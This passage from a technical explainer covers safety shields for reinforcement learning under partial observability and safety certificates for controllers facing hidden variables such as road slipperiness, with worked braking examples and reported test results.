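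### Allowing only what is safe in every possible state

A safety filter can also account for uncertainty about the true state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses a shield, a filter that removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. The shield maintains the set of all states consistent with the history. After each action and observation, it updates the set to include every state that the system could have reached from the old set and that could have produced the new observation. It permits an action only if, whatever the next observation is, some way of acting afterwards is certain to avoid the unsafe set.

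If gaps of 12, 13 and 14 metres are all possible, the shield forbids the car in the earlier braking example from coasting, because coasting is unsafe at 12 metres, even if that gap is very unlikely. With the lorry and the motorcycle, no action is safe in both states, so the shield must act earlier and block any action that could lead the car into that situation. For the opaque bottle, the shield would forbid pouring until some observation ruled out a full bottle.

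Such a filter can make gathering information worthwhile. In Carr and colleagues' Evade task, an agent with a limited view has to reach an exit without meeting a faster robot, and it may scan the whole grid instead of moving. At one point the filter blocked two of the agent's moves, and the agent scanned. Scanning can reduce the set of possible states and make more moves available again.

Designers must know every transition that can occur and which observations each state can produce, but they don't need the probabilities. A single missing transition can invalidate the guarantee. If the only aim is to avoid unsafe states, the model can also include transitions that never happen, which make the shield more cautious but not less safe. One sentence in the paper states this requirement backwards, but the formal definition is correct.

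Carr and colleagues tested this on six small grid problems. Without a shield, a standard learning algorithm violated the requirement in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 episodes during training, and violations continued afterwards. With a shield, there were no violations. Phasing the shield out led to 27 violations during training and 5 afterwards, while switching it off suddenly led to 1,867 during training and 502 afterwards. So the policy learns much of the shield's behaviour, but safety is guaranteed only while the shield is active.

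Such a shield is hard to build for a camera because designers must list the possible observations for each state. They can do this for Evade, which has 4,232 states on a 6-by-6 grid, but not for every image a street could produce. A calibrated perception-error bound could supply the set of possible states instead, but the guarantee would then hold only with the probability of that bound. The shield also treats a one-in-a-million collision the same as a likely one. In Evade, many of the actions it blocked would very rarely have caused a collision, so it added little to the reward.

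### Accepting a limited risk from a hidden variable

Jing and Nakahira (2025), in *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics*, instead permit a stated probability of failure. Their controller observes a state x, such as position and speed, but not a latent variable w, such as how slippery the road is. The available recordings come from human drivers who could see w, but they don't include w itself.

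Such recordings can be dangerously misleading. Suppose the road is icy half the time, and light braking slows a car by 2 metres per second on a dry road and not at all on ice. Drivers brake lightly in 90 per cent of dry cases and 10 per cent of icy ones, so light braking in the recordings slows cars by an average of 1.8 metres per second. A controller that cannot see the ice, and so brakes lightly whether or not the road is icy, would slow the car by an average of only 1.0 metre per second.

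Jing and Nakahira describe one way to correct this, which uses a recorded variable m through which the action has its whole effect. Brake pressure might serve. The correction is

P(x′ | x, u) = Σ over m of P(m | x, u) · Σ over u′ of P(u′ | x) · P(x′ | x, u′, m),

where the left side describes a controller that chooses u without seeing w, and designers can estimate every term on the right from the recordings. The inner sum averages over all the actions drivers took, which removes the link between their choice and the ice. The hidden variable must not affect m except through the driver. Anti-lock brakes, which reduce the pressure when the wheels slip, would violate this assumption.

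The certificate compares each proposed action with a reference policy. Let Q(x, u) be the probability that the rest of the run is safe if the controller takes action u in state x and then follows the reference policy. An action is acceptable if Q(x, u) is at least the average of Q over the reference policy's choices in that state. If the reference policy picks each of two actions half the time, and their values are 0.95 and 0.85, the average is 0.90 and only the first is acceptable. At least one action always passes, because the highest value is never below the average.

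If every action passes this test, the expected probability of a safe run never falls. A run is therefore at least as likely to be safe as if the reference policy had been used from the start. This limits the method, because designers who want a guarantee of 80 per cent need a reference policy that already achieves it.

In the simulation, a car had to obey a varying speed limit for 10 steps on a road whose slipperiness was hidden, and a 20 per cent risk of failure was allowed. The method met this target, while a barrier-function controller that used the recordings without correcting for the hidden slipperiness did not. But Jing and Nakahira gave their controller an unbiased estimate of Q instead of learning one from recordings, so the test does not show how estimation errors would affect safety.

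The guarantee also relies on the assumption that, given the current x, the hidden variable does not depend on the past. Under this assumption, a car that has just skidded is no more likely to meet ice than a car at the same x that hasn't. A car usually takes more than one time step to cross a patch of ice, so this assumption would need checking before anyone relied on the guarantee on a road.

### A hazard missing from the chosen state

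Jing and Nakahira define safety only in terms of the visible state, x. A hidden variable may affect whether the car breaks the speed limit, but the safety requirement cannot include that variable. If the wax temperature were hidden, nobody could write "stay below 72 degrees" as a condition on x.

Any certificate has the same limit, because it covers only the hazards included in its definitions and models. If a child steps between the braking car and the stopped vehicle, the car can meet its one-metre requirement at every step and still hit the child. The proof is still correct, because its definition of "unsafe" did not include the child. Similarly, a search tree cannot contain a cyclist that the simulator does not model, and a calibrated bound on the error in the gap does not account for ice. Nakamura and colleagues state that, for filters built on a world model, even an optimal solution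 would give an assurance only with respect to the data used to train the model and its failure classifier.

Better perception does not help with this kind of omission, nor does a longer horizon or a larger perturbation budget. The measures of Kim and colleagues cannot detect it, because they need a label for the failure. In the wax task, the researchers had that label only because they had mounted a thermal camera. If they had labelled visible melting as the failure instead, the colour camera would probably have scored nearly as well as it did for spilled rice, and the measurements would not have shown that temperature mattered.
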